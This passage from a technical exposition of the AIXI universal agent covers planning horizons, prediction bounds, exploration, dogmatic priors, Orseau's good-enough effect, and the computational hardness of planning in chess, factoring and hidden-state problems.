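| rₖ + … + rₘ | Ranks the possible futures | Goal |

Any program whose output doesn't match the agent's history drops out of the sum, so the formula has no separate rule for learning. Dividing the remaining weights by their total would turn them into probabilities, but it wouldn't change the agent's choice because it would scale the value of every action equally.

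The predictor also forecasts rewards, because they are part of the percepts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI begins without knowing how its environment behaves or what the environment rewards. The only goal in the formula is to maximize the sum of the rewards.

### How the horizon changes the decision

An agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one. Two hypotheses fit the agent's history equally well. Under hypothesis A, the risky action always gives a reward of 1, and under hypothesis B it always gives 0. The program for B is one bit shorter, so B has twice the weight of A, and A has a probability of 1/3.

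With a horizon of one step, the risky action is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.33. The safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses it.

With a horizon of three steps, the agent can try the risky action first to learn which hypothesis is true. If it is A, the agent keeps taking the risky action and collects 3, and if it is B, the agent gets nothing on the first step and then plays safe twice, collecting 1. The expected total is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.67. The agent therefore takes the risky action first, because the expected total is only 1.5 if it plays safe on all three steps or waits until the second step to try the risky action.

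| Horizon | Risky action first | Safe action throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 6.33 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 66.33 | 50.00 |

The predictor is identical in every row, with the same probability for A and the same code length for any given history, but the agent's behaviour changes with the horizon. More generally, if B's program is d bits shorter than A's, the risk is worth taking when the horizon is longer than 2^d steps. A ten-bit difference would be negligible in the size of a compressed gigabyte, but it would leave any agent with a horizon of 1,024 steps or less with no reason to try the risky action.

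In this example, the agent that gets more reward also has percepts that are harder to compress. Both hypotheses predict the safe reward with certainty, so an agent that always plays safe has no log loss. The log loss on the first risky action is log2(3), or 1.58 bits, if the action is rewarded and log2(1.5), or 0.58 bits, if it isn't, for an expected loss of 0.92 bits. An agent that tried to make its percepts as compressible as possible would never take the risky action.

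AIXI's formula contains no explicit instruction to experiment, but Hutter says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that exploration follows from learning combined with long-term planning. His example is a choice between two medical treatments of unknown effectiveness. A doctor has to weigh the harm to patients who are given the worse treatment in testing against the benefit to those the knowledge will help.

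Hutter considered the horizon the one important setting that the theory leaves open, though he wasn't sure how much it matters. Making it infinite doesn't always work. He imagines an agent that can take l days of paid holiday after working √l days in a row without pay. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would bring about 73. But if the agent lives forever, working one more day always earns a longer holiday, so it keeps working and never collects any reward. This happens even to AIμ, which already knows the true probabilities, so better prediction can't fix it.

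A common alternative is to give later rewards less weight. The version of AIXI in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) multiplies each reward by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the agent effectively looks about a hundred steps ahead. Hutter objects in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that, for any fixed horizon, some problems require a longer one. He suggests a discount under which the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, so that a five-year-old plans five years ahead.

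### Predicting a sequence as a special case

Sequence prediction can be framed as a guessing game for AIXI to play. The environment has a hidden sequence of bits. On each step the agent's action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it's wrong. The guesses don't affect the sequence.

If the agent knows μ, planning is trivial. A guess affects only its own reward, so the agent gets the highest expected total by guessing the more probable bit every time. The horizon makes no difference, and the agent gains nothing by experimenting. The agent's value is the number of steps minus its expected number of mistakes. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9, an agent that guesses 1 a hundred times has a value of 90.

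Many ordinary decisions resemble this game. Taking an umbrella, for example, doesn't change the weather. Hutter calls such settings passive. Suppose carrying an umbrella always brings a loss of 0.2 and getting wet a loss of 1. Carrying the umbrella is then best whenever the probability of rain is above 0.2. Someone who estimates that probability at 0.15 when it is really 0.25 will leave the umbrella at home and have an expected loss of 0.25 instead of 0.2.

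Forecasting errors can add only a limited amount of loss in such a setting. If the forecast for a yes-or-no outcome is off by δ, the agent may underestimate the loss from the option it chooses by up to δ and overestimate the loss from the better option by up to δ, so its mistake adds at most 2δ to its loss on that step. The earlier limit on the Solomonoff predictor's squared errors was about 0.35 × K(μ), so the expected sum of its errors over n steps is at most √(0.35 × K(μ) × n), and the extra loss is at most twice that. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the extra loss over a million days is at most about 37,000, or 0.037 a day.

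Hutter gives a sharper bound. If L is the expected total loss of an agent that knows μ, an agent that uses the Solomonoff predictor has an expected extra loss of at most

2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2√(L × ln 2 × K(μ)).

Suppose the informed agent loses 0.1 a day, or 100,000 over the same million days. The extra loss is then at most about 18,000. After 100 million days it is at most about 168,000, less than two percent of the ten million the informed agent loses. Hutter's earlier paper, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, also showed that the number of extra wrong guesses grows at most with the square root of the number of unavoidable ones.

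These results are the best support for the claim that good prediction leads to good action. They assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the weather and that the agent sees the weather whatever it decides. In medicine or chess, a forecasting error of δ can lead to a loss far greater than 2δ, because a single wrong action may remove every later chance of reward.

If AIXI's mixture contained only passive environments, AIXI would make the same decisions as the Solomonoff predictor and inherit its bounds. The full mixture also contains programs in which a guess changes later parts of the sequence, so AIXI's design does not assume that its guesses have no effect. In 2009, Hutter listed as an open problem whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's method.

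### When the agent is told only whether it was right

Hutter's weak bound for AIXI in this guessing game is about 2^K mistakes for a sequence of complexity K. He assumed that the sequence is deterministic and that the agent observes only its reward.

The agent has full information, because its guess and its reward together reveal the bit. If it guesses 1 and gets no reward, the bit was 0. The difference is in how much can be proved from each mistake.

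The Solomonoff predictor divides its probability between 0 and 1 and guesses the more probable bit. When it guesses wrong, the programs that predicted that bit drop out, removing at least half the total weight. If the correct program is 20 bits long, it has a weight of 2^-20 and never drops out, so the predictor can make at most 20 mistakes. In this simple case, the limit is slightly better than the 28 mistakes mentioned earlier, which come from a more general bound.

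AIXI compares the probability of a reward if it guesses 0 with the probability of a reward if it guesses 1. These needn't add up to 1, because ξ includes programs in which both guesses fail and programs in which both succeed. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.009, AIXI guesses 0, and a mistake removes only one percent of the weight. The correct program, which has weight 2^-20, predicts a reward for the right guess, and AIXI chose a guess with at least as much weight behind it, so the proof guarantees only that each mistake removes at least 2^-20. As the total weight is at most 1, the proof allows up to 2^20 mistakes. Hutter couldn't construct a sequence on which AIXI does nearly this badly, so the weakness may lie in the proof.

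When there are more than two possible guesses, one failed guess doesn't reveal the right one. Hutter describes a class of tasks in which one action out of many earns a reward and the rest earn nothing. A combination lock with a million codes is an example. Specifying one code takes about 20 bits. Someone who sees the lock opened once knows the code, but an agent that is told only that its attempts have failed may need 999,999 failures to identify it. No policy can avoid this for every possible code.

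Information from elsewhere can reduce the number of attempts. Hutter notes that after some experience, the relevant quantity is the complexity of the environment given what the agent has observed. If a note reveals 17 of the code's 20 bits, only 2^3 = 8 codes remain. This favours the idea behind the prize, since an agent that has learned from text may need much less trial and error, provided the text contains information about the lock.

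### What the construction proves

Given ξ, a reward, a finite horizon and unlimited computation, AIXI's formula defines an optimal action for every history. Optimal here means that no other policy has a higher expected reward under ξ. Hutter also assumes finitely many actions and percepts and bounded rewards, so that every maximum and average exists. Legg-Hutter intelligence averages a policy's value over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight as ξ does, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

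How well AIXI performs in its true environment depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a prior under which the agent expects endless punishment if it ever departs from an arbitrary policy.

Hutter concludes that the theory solves all the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones (his quotation marks). Those problems are large, because the computation expectimax requires grows exponentially with the horizon. Even in theory, an agent may not need to predict every percept to choose good actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes an agent that uses a similar mixture to predict returns, the total rewards that follow its actions, instead of percepts.

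A better compressor can make an agent worse when its planner is limited, so the construction doesn't show that better compression improves such an agent. Suppose an agent lives for ten steps but looks only one step ahead. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time. A tempting action gives 0.6 once, and no action gives any reward after that. One predictor assigns the 0.6 a probability of 2/3 and no reward the remaining 1/3, so the tempting action has an expected reward of 0.4. The agent plays safe and earns 5 in total. A better predictor is certain of the 0.6 and would encode it in 0.58 fewer bits, but it leads the agent to take the tempting action and earn only 0.6 in total. An agent that planned all ten steps would play safe with either predictor, as long as both predicted that the rewards would stop.

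## Exploration and the choice of prior

AIXI's planner must predict the result of every action the agent might take, but the agent sees the result of only one action at each step. This is harmless in weather forecasting, but in other environments an agent can stay wrong forever about an action it avoids. For example, a commuter who always rides the train learns that it takes 40 minutes. If she believes the bus takes 60 minutes when it really takes 25, her forecasts for the train will all be accurate, but she will never observe anything that corrects her belief about the bus.

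### On-policy and counterfactual prediction

AIXI learns to predict well what follows the actions it actually takes (on-policy prediction), as distinct from what would have followed other actions (counterfactual prediction). In his doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike proved that if an agent follows a policy π in an environment that belongs to the mixture ξ, the value that ξ assigns to π approaches π's true value with probability 1. Hutter had earlier proved a weaker version.

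The theorem also holds for a predictor that uses only the shortest program consistent with the history. An agent that ideally compresses everything it observes will therefore eventually judge its own policy correctly, but it may not find a better one, because it may never try a policy that it underrates.

Hutter recognized in 2003 that AIXI will act like AIμ, the agent that knows the true probabilities, only if its predictions become accurate for the actions it doesn't take as well as those it does. He called environments where this happens uniform, and conceded that some relevant environments aren't. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that understanding data is compression, but that science also involves designing experiments to gain extra knowledge.

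### An irreversible first action

Hutter's simplest example has two possible environments, and only the agent's first action matters. In one, starting with action 0 brings a reward of 1 on every step from then on, and starting with action 1 brings a reward of 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

An agent that lives for 1,000 steps can earn 1,000 if it knows which environment it is in. If it doesn't know, whichever action it chooses earns 1,000 in one environment and nothing in the other. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected 500 in both. No policy, including AIXI's, comes close to the optimum in both environments.

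The prediction problem, however, is trivial. If both environments start with equal weight, the first reward has a log loss of one bit and reveals the environment. The other 999 rewards add nothing, so the total code length is one bit whether the agent earned 1,000 or 0. The guarantee for the Solomonoff predictor limits how many bits it wastes, but any amount of reward can depend on one bit. A faster learner would do no better, because the information arrives only after the agent has chosen.

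Hutter suggested that it would be fairer to count this as one wrong decision than as a loss of 1,000, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. He would count a decision as wrong if AIμ would have acted differently after the same history, and call AIXI asymptotically optimal in an environment if the fraction of wrong decisions tends to zero. He claimed that AIXI with a growing horizon achieves this in every environment "of relevance". He added the qualification because he wasn't sure whether the claim would fail in some strange environments.

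### One paying action among many

Good prediction doesn't guarantee success, even when every action is reversible. Suppose that one of 2^n actions always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, as with the combination lock earlier. Specifying the rewarded action takes only n bits, but an agent with no other information has to try the actions one by one, which takes about 2^(n−1) attempts on average. For n = 20, that is about 524,288 attempts.

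The code length shows no sign of this difficulty. Let N be the number of actions, all equally likely to be the paying one. The probability that the first success comes on attempt k is

(N−1)/N × (N−2)/(N−1) × … × 1/(N−k+1) = 1/N.

The record of failures and the final success therefore takes log2(N) = 20 bits to encode, whether the agent succeeds on the third attempt or the 900,000th. The first failure takes about 0.0000014 bits. A predictor that always predicts failure is almost always right but gives almost no help in finding the rewarded action.

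The difficulty of opening the lock depends heavily on its feedback. If the lock indicates whether each failed code was too high or too low, the agent can halve the remaining range each time and needs at most 21 attempts. A program for this lock needs only a few more instructions than a program for one without this feedback, so the two environments have nearly the same complexity.

Hutter used the silent lock to explain why AIXI lacks bounds like those for the Solomonoff predictor. For an agent in a deterministic environment, no error bound that depends only on K(μ) can improve on the earlier figure of about 2^K(μ). Hutter called that figure vacuous because agents run for far fewer steps. Useful bounds have to take account of other properties of the environment, such as whether the effects of the distant past fade or whether the agent's actions influence the environment.

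### The dogmatic prior

The lock and the irreversible choice are hard for any agent. AIXI has a further problem that comes from its prior, and thus from the choice of reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. In the paper, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

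Choose any computable policy π, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and a small threshold ε, say 0.1. Now define a world ν with two rules. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. If the agent ever departs from π, it gets a reward of 0 on that step and on every later one. The new prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, is

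ξ′ = 0.5 × ν + 0.05 × ξ,

where 0.05 is ε/2. This is a legitimate universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Both ν and ξ gave its history the same probability, so their relative weights haven't changed. The world ν still has 0.5/0.55, or 0.909, of the total, and ξ has 0.05/0.55, or 0.091. The agent now compares its options:

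- If it departs from π, it expects 0 in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value is at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091.
- If it continues with π, ν and ξ agree about what will happen, so the value is the one ξ gives to π. The theorem requires this to be more than 0.1.

The agent continues with π. The same calculation applies at the next step, and the agent departs from π only if π's expected value falls to 0.1 or below. With a smaller ε, π can do even worse before the agent tries anything else.

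While the agent avoids the right button, its experience can't reduce the weight of ν. Suppose the agent reads an encyclopedia that describes people who pressed the right button and prospered. The text has the same probability under ν and ξ, so reading it doesn't change the weights. A single press of the right button that brought any reward would rule out ν, but the agent never presses it.

Compression is almost unaffected. Along π, ξ′ gives every history 0.55 times the probability that ξ gives it. The code length is therefore greater by

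log2(1/0.55) = log2(2/1.1) = 0.86 bits

in total, however long the history is. For a history the size of enwik9, the difference would be less than one bit in a billion bytes. Even those 0.86 bits are only there because the weights add up to 0.55. In his thesis, Leike gives another version in which each environment has a twin that punishes departures from π, and the weights are arranged so that the new mixture agrees exactly with ξ along π. The extra code length is then zero.

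ξ′ also predicts well off the path. Since 5 percent of it is a copy of ξ, its code length for any history is at most log2(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, more than that of ξ. If something forced the agent to press the right button, it would learn quickly. The agent can behave as badly as the chosen policy even though its predictor compresses every history to within a few bits of what ξ achieves.

In Leike and Hutter's example of the guessing game, a policy π that guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly has an average reward of 1/3. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. In a choice among slot machines, AIXI can stay forever with any machine that pays something on average. A single-step horizon removes the problem in the guessing game. When the agent has learned to expect that π will guess the next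 bit wrong, the expected next reward is near zero, so the theorem's condition fails and the agent has nothing to lose by departing from π.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent that acts for m steps. Its reference machine puts a string of m bits in front of each program, and these bits determine which of the agent's actions are swapped before the program reads them. All such strings have equal weight, so every program that rewards the left button has a counterpart of equal weight that rewards the right button. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior increases the predictor's loss by at most m bits. They call the machine unnatural, partly because all of its programs are longer than m bits.

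The choice of reference machine can also leave AIXItl, the computable variant that runs only programs with proven estimates of their own performance, with no programs to run. Leike describes a reference machine that at step k spends k steps looking for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the machine never finds one and behaves like a normal machine. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't prove that any program's estimates are reliable.

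### What remains of AIXI's optimality

The invariance theorem says that changing the reference machine changes code lengths by at most a constant. There can be no similar theorem for AIXI's value, because a suitable dogmatic prior brings that value within any chosen distance of the value of the policy π in every environment, however good or bad π is. In 2003, Hutter described AIXI's dependence on the machine as slight, but the 2015 paper, which he co-wrote, calls AIXI "a relative theory".

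Legg-Hutter intelligence also depends on the choice of reference machine. AIXI has the highest score when the test and the agent use the same machine, but Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They also show that changing the test while keeping the agent fixed can have the same effect. If AIXI's first action is to press the left button, the test can put 99.9 percent of its weight on a world that gives reward 0 forever after that action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while a policy that always presses the right button scores at least 0.999. A test chosen in the same way can give a policy that does nothing a score close to the maximum.

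Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal if all computable environments are counted, even one that always presses the left button. If a rival policy acts differently from the first after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well as the first policy in all of them.

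One defence of AIXI is that the dogmatic prior is contrived. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes every departure from π is about as long as one that rewards every departure, so it is plausible that their effects roughly cancel. But nobody has proved that they do, and a difference of a few bits in program length can change the action AIXI chooses. Even if they did cancel, a result by Laurent Orseau would still apply, because it covers every prior that gives all computable environments a positive weight.

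### Orseau's good enough effect

Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its current history.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. The familiar action yields a reward of 0.5 on every step. The other starts a detour with no reward, which lasts so long that the agent gives almost no weight to the rewards after it. Detours that begin later last longer, which keeps the value of a detour started at step t to at most 1/t.

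Suppose AIXI took infinitely many detours. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its value at the start of each detour would approach the true value, which is zero. But the true environment always keeps at least its prior weight w, because it is deterministic and always consistent with the history. Staying with the familiar action is worth 0.5 in that environment, so AIXI's estimate of the best available value can't fall below 0.5 × w. This is a contradiction, so there is a last detour, after which AIXI always takes the familiar action.

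In this environment AIXI is right to stop, because the detours are worthless. A second environment could be identical up to some step after the last detour, but give a reward of 1 for the neglected action from then on. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way. It receives 0.5 per step forever when it could receive 1. Its rewards are constant, and its predictor soon encodes them using almost no bits. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected benefit of another test is too small.

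The second environment is also a counterexample to Hutter's claim that AIXI's fraction of wrong decisions tends to zero, unless one dismisses such environments as irrelevant. Dismissing them would be hard to justify, since they only require one thing to change after the agent has stopped checking. This would happen to the commuter if the city built a bus lane after the commuter had given up on a slow bus.

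Recent papers differ on whether AIXI eventually behaves optimally in every environment with nonzero prior probability. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* still states that it does, which Orseau's theorem contradicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from the same year, correctly treats the claim as a failed conjecture.

### Hutter's replies

Hutter is right, in one sense, that learning combined with long-term planning leads to the right exploration. AIXI tests an action exactly when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by testing. *From AGI to ASI* contrasts AIXI, which stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, with programs that get a bonus for anything new and may keep exploring without benefit. If the prior is reasonable, an agent that explores more than AIXI gets less reward on average.

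But the agent uses its prior to estimate the value of information, so long-term planning leads to exploration only if the agent doesn't already believe that exploration is ruinous. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, a long enough horizon always made the test worthwhile, because a failed test lost only one step's reward. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects a failed test to lose all future reward. Since the value is an average, the limit of 0.091 on departing from π stays the same even when the agent looks a thousand times further ahead.

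Hutter's main positive result, the self-optimizing theorem, concerns an agent that uses a mixture over a narrower class than all computable environments. If some policy approaches the optimal value in every environment in the class, the agent that maximizes expected reward under the mixture does too. Hutter lists slot machines, classification tasks, repeated games and prediction problems among the classes that meet this condition.

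Leike points out that people have often misread the theorem's condition. The policy must approach the optimum on the histories that occur when the mixture agent is in control, not just on those the policy generates itself. The mixture agent's histories may contain very little exploration. A policy that can start learning afresh after any history satisfies the condition.

Such a policy exists if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get back to any situation, and the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Suppose thorough exploration takes 1,000 steps. That is a tenth of a horizon of 10,000 steps but only a thousandth of a horizon of a million, so the time lost by starting again becomes negligible as the horizon grows. If the horizon stays bounded, the guarantee fails even in ergodic environments, and a dogmatic prior can again keep the agent on a poor policy.

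The theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including both versions of the irreversible first action, so no policy can meet the theorem's condition.

### Agents with added exploration

Several researchers have repaired AIXI by making it explore more than it would if it only maximized its own expected reward. In the table below, the shortfall is the difference between the best value available from the current history and the value of the agent's policy, both measured in the true environment.

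| Agent | When it explores | What happens to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | When it can expect to learn more than a threshold, which falls over time | Its average over time tends to 0, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | When a hypothesis drawn at random favours a different policy | Its expected value tends to 0 |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | At a fixed rate | It ends up within a margin that depends on the rate |

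Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp in 2013. The agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain about which environment it is in. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for a whole effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in its discounting. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. In the earlier example with the safe and risky actions, the result of the first risky action reveals which hypothesis is true, so the expected information gain equals the expected log loss of 0.92 bits. BayesExp therefore takes the risky action once its threshold is below 0.92 bits.

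High log loss doesn't always mean high information gain. Predicting a fair coin gives a log loss of one bit per toss, but the agent learns nothing from the tosses about which environment it is in. Leike notes that an agent rewarded for unpredictable percepts gets distracted by such noise. Although it ignores reward, an agent that maximizes information gain avoids this distraction and also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which is counterfactual knowledge that AIXI lacks.

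Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is simpler. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for an effective horizon before drawing again. If the hypothesis is accurate, the agent acts well. If it is too optimistic, the rewards fall short of its predictions and it loses weight. Hypotheses that are too pessimistic lose weight when the agent follows a more accurate one and gets more reward than they predicted. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about one draw in eleven comes from ξ instead of ν. Sooner or later, the best policy for one of these draws is likely to depart from π, and the first reward after that disproves the threat.

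This extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike compares the two methods on a row of slot machines. Suppose the first machine pays 0.999 every time, one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent knows all this except which machine pays 1. Over 1,000 steps, the agent that maximizes expected reward stays with the first machine and falls short of the best possible total by 1. Thompson sampling tries the others until it finds the right one, and falls short by about 500. It then earns more per step, but would need hundreds of thousands of steps to catch up.

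Optimism is another remedy. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its history, so it tries an action unless it has reason to think the action is bad. Leike credits Peter Sunehag and Hutter with showing that optimism can also achieve asymptotic optimality.

Researchers are still correcting the theory. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that Wyeth (2025) found unjustified assumptions in the original attempt to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal. It suggests making the agent take random actions at a small fixed rate, and proves that the agent's policy then comes close to optimal. A gap remains because the agent never stops taking random actions.

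None of these guarantees protects an agent from irreversible mistakes. An agent that falls into a trap where every action pays 0 has no shortfall from then on, because no better action is available. But avoiding every apparent trap could mean missing a large reward hidden in one of them. Leike puts this as a dilemma that Toby Ord suggested to him: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

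The guarantees are more meaningful where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike shows that if the effect of earlier mistakes fades over time, an agent whose expected shortfall tends to zero also has an average reward that approaches the best possible average, given some conditions on its discounting. But all these results concern the limit, so an agent could waste its first billion steps and still satisfy them.

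### The search for a natural machine

A rule that excludes bad reference machines might avoid this trouble, and Markus Müller looked for one in 2010. He defined a random process that switches between universal machines, where the probability of each switch depends on the length of the interpreter one machine needs to simulate the other. The machines with the highest long-run probability would have been the natural ones, but Müller found that the process has no stable long-run distribution.

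Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it can run some ordinary machine U using a short interpreter, and U can run it using a short interpreter. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because that prior's machine needs about m extra bits to run U. The proposal is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine needs only log2(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run U, which is four bits when ε = 0.1. The length of the interpreter that U needs to run the dogmatic machine depends mainly on the length of the programs for U and π, so it is short when π is a simple policy such as always pressing the left button. The proposal also does not specify which machine should count as ordinary.

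Shane Legg and Joel Veness suggested a symmetric prior under which a policy of random actions has a Legg-Hutter intelligence of 1/2. This symmetry would make it harder to build in a preference for one action, but it wouldn't remove Orseau's "good enough" effect, which occurs on every machine.

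## How hard planning is when the model is already known

An agent that already knows the true environment μ doesn't need to explore, and a bad prior can't mislead it. Expectimax defines its best action exactly, but finding that action can take far more computation than describing or predicting the environment.

### Chess

The rules of chess fit into a very short program. *1K ZX Chess*, a 1982 program for a home computer with one kilobyte of memory, takes up 672 bytes. It leaves out castling and two other rules, but it includes a computer opponent. The current Hutter Prize record is about 165,000 times larger.

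Suppose an agent knows the rules of a game and plays someone who picks at random from the legal moves. If there are 30 legal replies, the best predictor gives each a probability of 1/30, for a log loss of 4.9 bits. The agent already has that predictor, so better compression can't help the agent. Prediction and planning are harder to separate when the opponent is perfect, which is the case Hutter analyses, because predicting perfect replies is as hard as playing perfectly.

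Expectimax considers every action and every percept at each step, so a tree with horizon m has (actions × percepts)^m endings. Claude Shannon made this kind of estimate for chess in 1950. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each player. A move and a reply can then be chosen in about 1,000 ways, which gives 1,000^40 = 10^120 lines of play. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10^103 years to finish.

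Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, which the computer needs to evaluate only once. Shannon put the number of possible chess positions at about 10^43. Evaluating them at a billion per second would still take about 3 × 10^26 years. Noughts and crosses has at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 lines of play, which a computer can examine in well under a second. Descriptions of the two games differ by a few hundred bytes, so the length of a model is almost useless for predicting how much work it takes to plan with it.

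Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play in a version of chess on an n-by-n board grows exponentially with n. Enlarging the board from 8 to 80 squares a side adds only a few bits to a program that stores n as a number. The theorem assumes that n can grow without limit and leaves out the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so it doesn't apply to ordinary chess. A finite table of perfect moves exists for the ordinary board, though nobody could compute or store it.

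Most agents don't need to play perfectly. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining a tiny part of the game tree, because they cut off most lines early and estimate who is winning. Hutter says that without such shortcuts, a minimax program with a reasonable amount of time is "a very poor player". Good estimates can be calculated from the rules, so they would add nothing for an agent with unlimited time, but they account for most of the difference between playing badly and playing well for one with a few seconds per move.

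### A puzzle with a short rule

In some problems, even a moderately good answer is hard to find. Suppose the environment contains a number n, the product of two primes, and the agent has to name two numbers greater than 1. The reward is 1 if their product is n and 0 otherwise. If n is 8,051, predicting the reward for the answer 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, but finding that answer by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions.

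Now let n have 617 digits. Storing it takes 256 bytes, and the rest of the environment needs only a few instructions. The agent can still predict the reward for any answer in a fraction of a second, with zero log loss. But finding the factors by trial division could mean trying about 10^305 primes. Much better methods exist, but no published one would let ordinary computers factor well-chosen numbers of this size in a feasible time. An agent that can't find the factors gets no reward, and it has no partial success to guide its search.

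Multiplying primes is a candidate one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The evidence that factoring, the reverse, is hard is that many people have tried and failed to find an easy way to do it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that any one-way function exists.

Hutter discusses a similar case, in which AIXI has to decrypt a message encrypted with RSA. The public key contains the product of two primes, and a short program can recover the message by factoring that product. AIXI therefore needs very little information to learn how to decrypt, even though the program is extremely slow. Hutter regards this separation of data from computing time as one of the key insights behind his theory.

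### Hutter's view of the difficulty

Hutter argues that unlimited computation would make optimal chess trivial but wouldn't do the same for driving a car or surviving in nature, because "it is a challenge itself to well-define the latter problems". He proposes AIXI as the definition. It is reasonable to define the problem before approximating a solution, since nobody can judge an approximation without knowing what it should approximate. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compares AIXI to John von Neumann's minimax theory, which defined optimal play before programmers found practical ways to approximate it.

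Hutter's account of how AIXI would learn chess leaves out the computation needed for planning. At first the agent makes illegal moves and loses every game. It learns the legal moves from its penalties, then learns to delay defeat for 20, 30 or 40 moves, and eventually wins by luck or guesses that checkmating the opponent is good. Once it knows all the rules, Hutter writes, it will "right away" reason that minimax is best and beat every grandmaster. That step includes searching Shannon's 10^120 lines of play. The earlier learning may require many games, but each game provides only a few dozen moves and a result.

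In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter acknowledges that exact planning is computable but takes time exponential in the horizon, which makes it intractable even for chess. He also says that the prediction part of AIXI has strong guarantees for finite amounts of data, while many results for the planning agent are only asymptotic.

That contrast is about learning, though, not computing time. The asymptotic theorems cover agents that have unlimited computation but don't know μ. In a known environment with a finite horizon, AIμ acts optimally from the first step, so it doesn't need to converge. A faster computer would help AIμ play chess, but it wouldn't provide the missing bounds on how quickly AIXI learns.

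### Planning with hidden information

If an agent always sees the complete state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action, planning time grows no faster than a power of the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved this in 1987 for finite and infinite horizons. Chess players can see the whole board, but chess remains intractable because its short rules define so many states.

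Planning is harder when part of the state is hidden. Suppose a doctor is choosing tests and treatments for a patient who has one of 100 possible conditions. The doctor knows how likely each condition is to change into any other, and how likely each test result is under each condition. Updating the probabilities of all the conditions takes about 100 × 100 multiplications per step, and predicting the next test result is then easy. But choosing the best test may require considering every result it could have, every action that could follow, and so on to the planning horizon.

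With only two actions and two percepts, the numbers grow as follows.

| Horizon | Updates needed to predict along one course of events | Endings of the expectimax tree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 20 | about 10^12 |
| 50 | 50 | about 10^30 |

Better algorithms can avoid much of this tree, but probably not enough of it in the worst case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that deciding whether any policy achieves a given expected result is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of hidden states. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

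Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, mention a later result that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if actions can't change the hidden state. The doctor's task would still be hard if it consisted only of choosing tests, so the difficulty doesn't depend on long chains of physical consequences.

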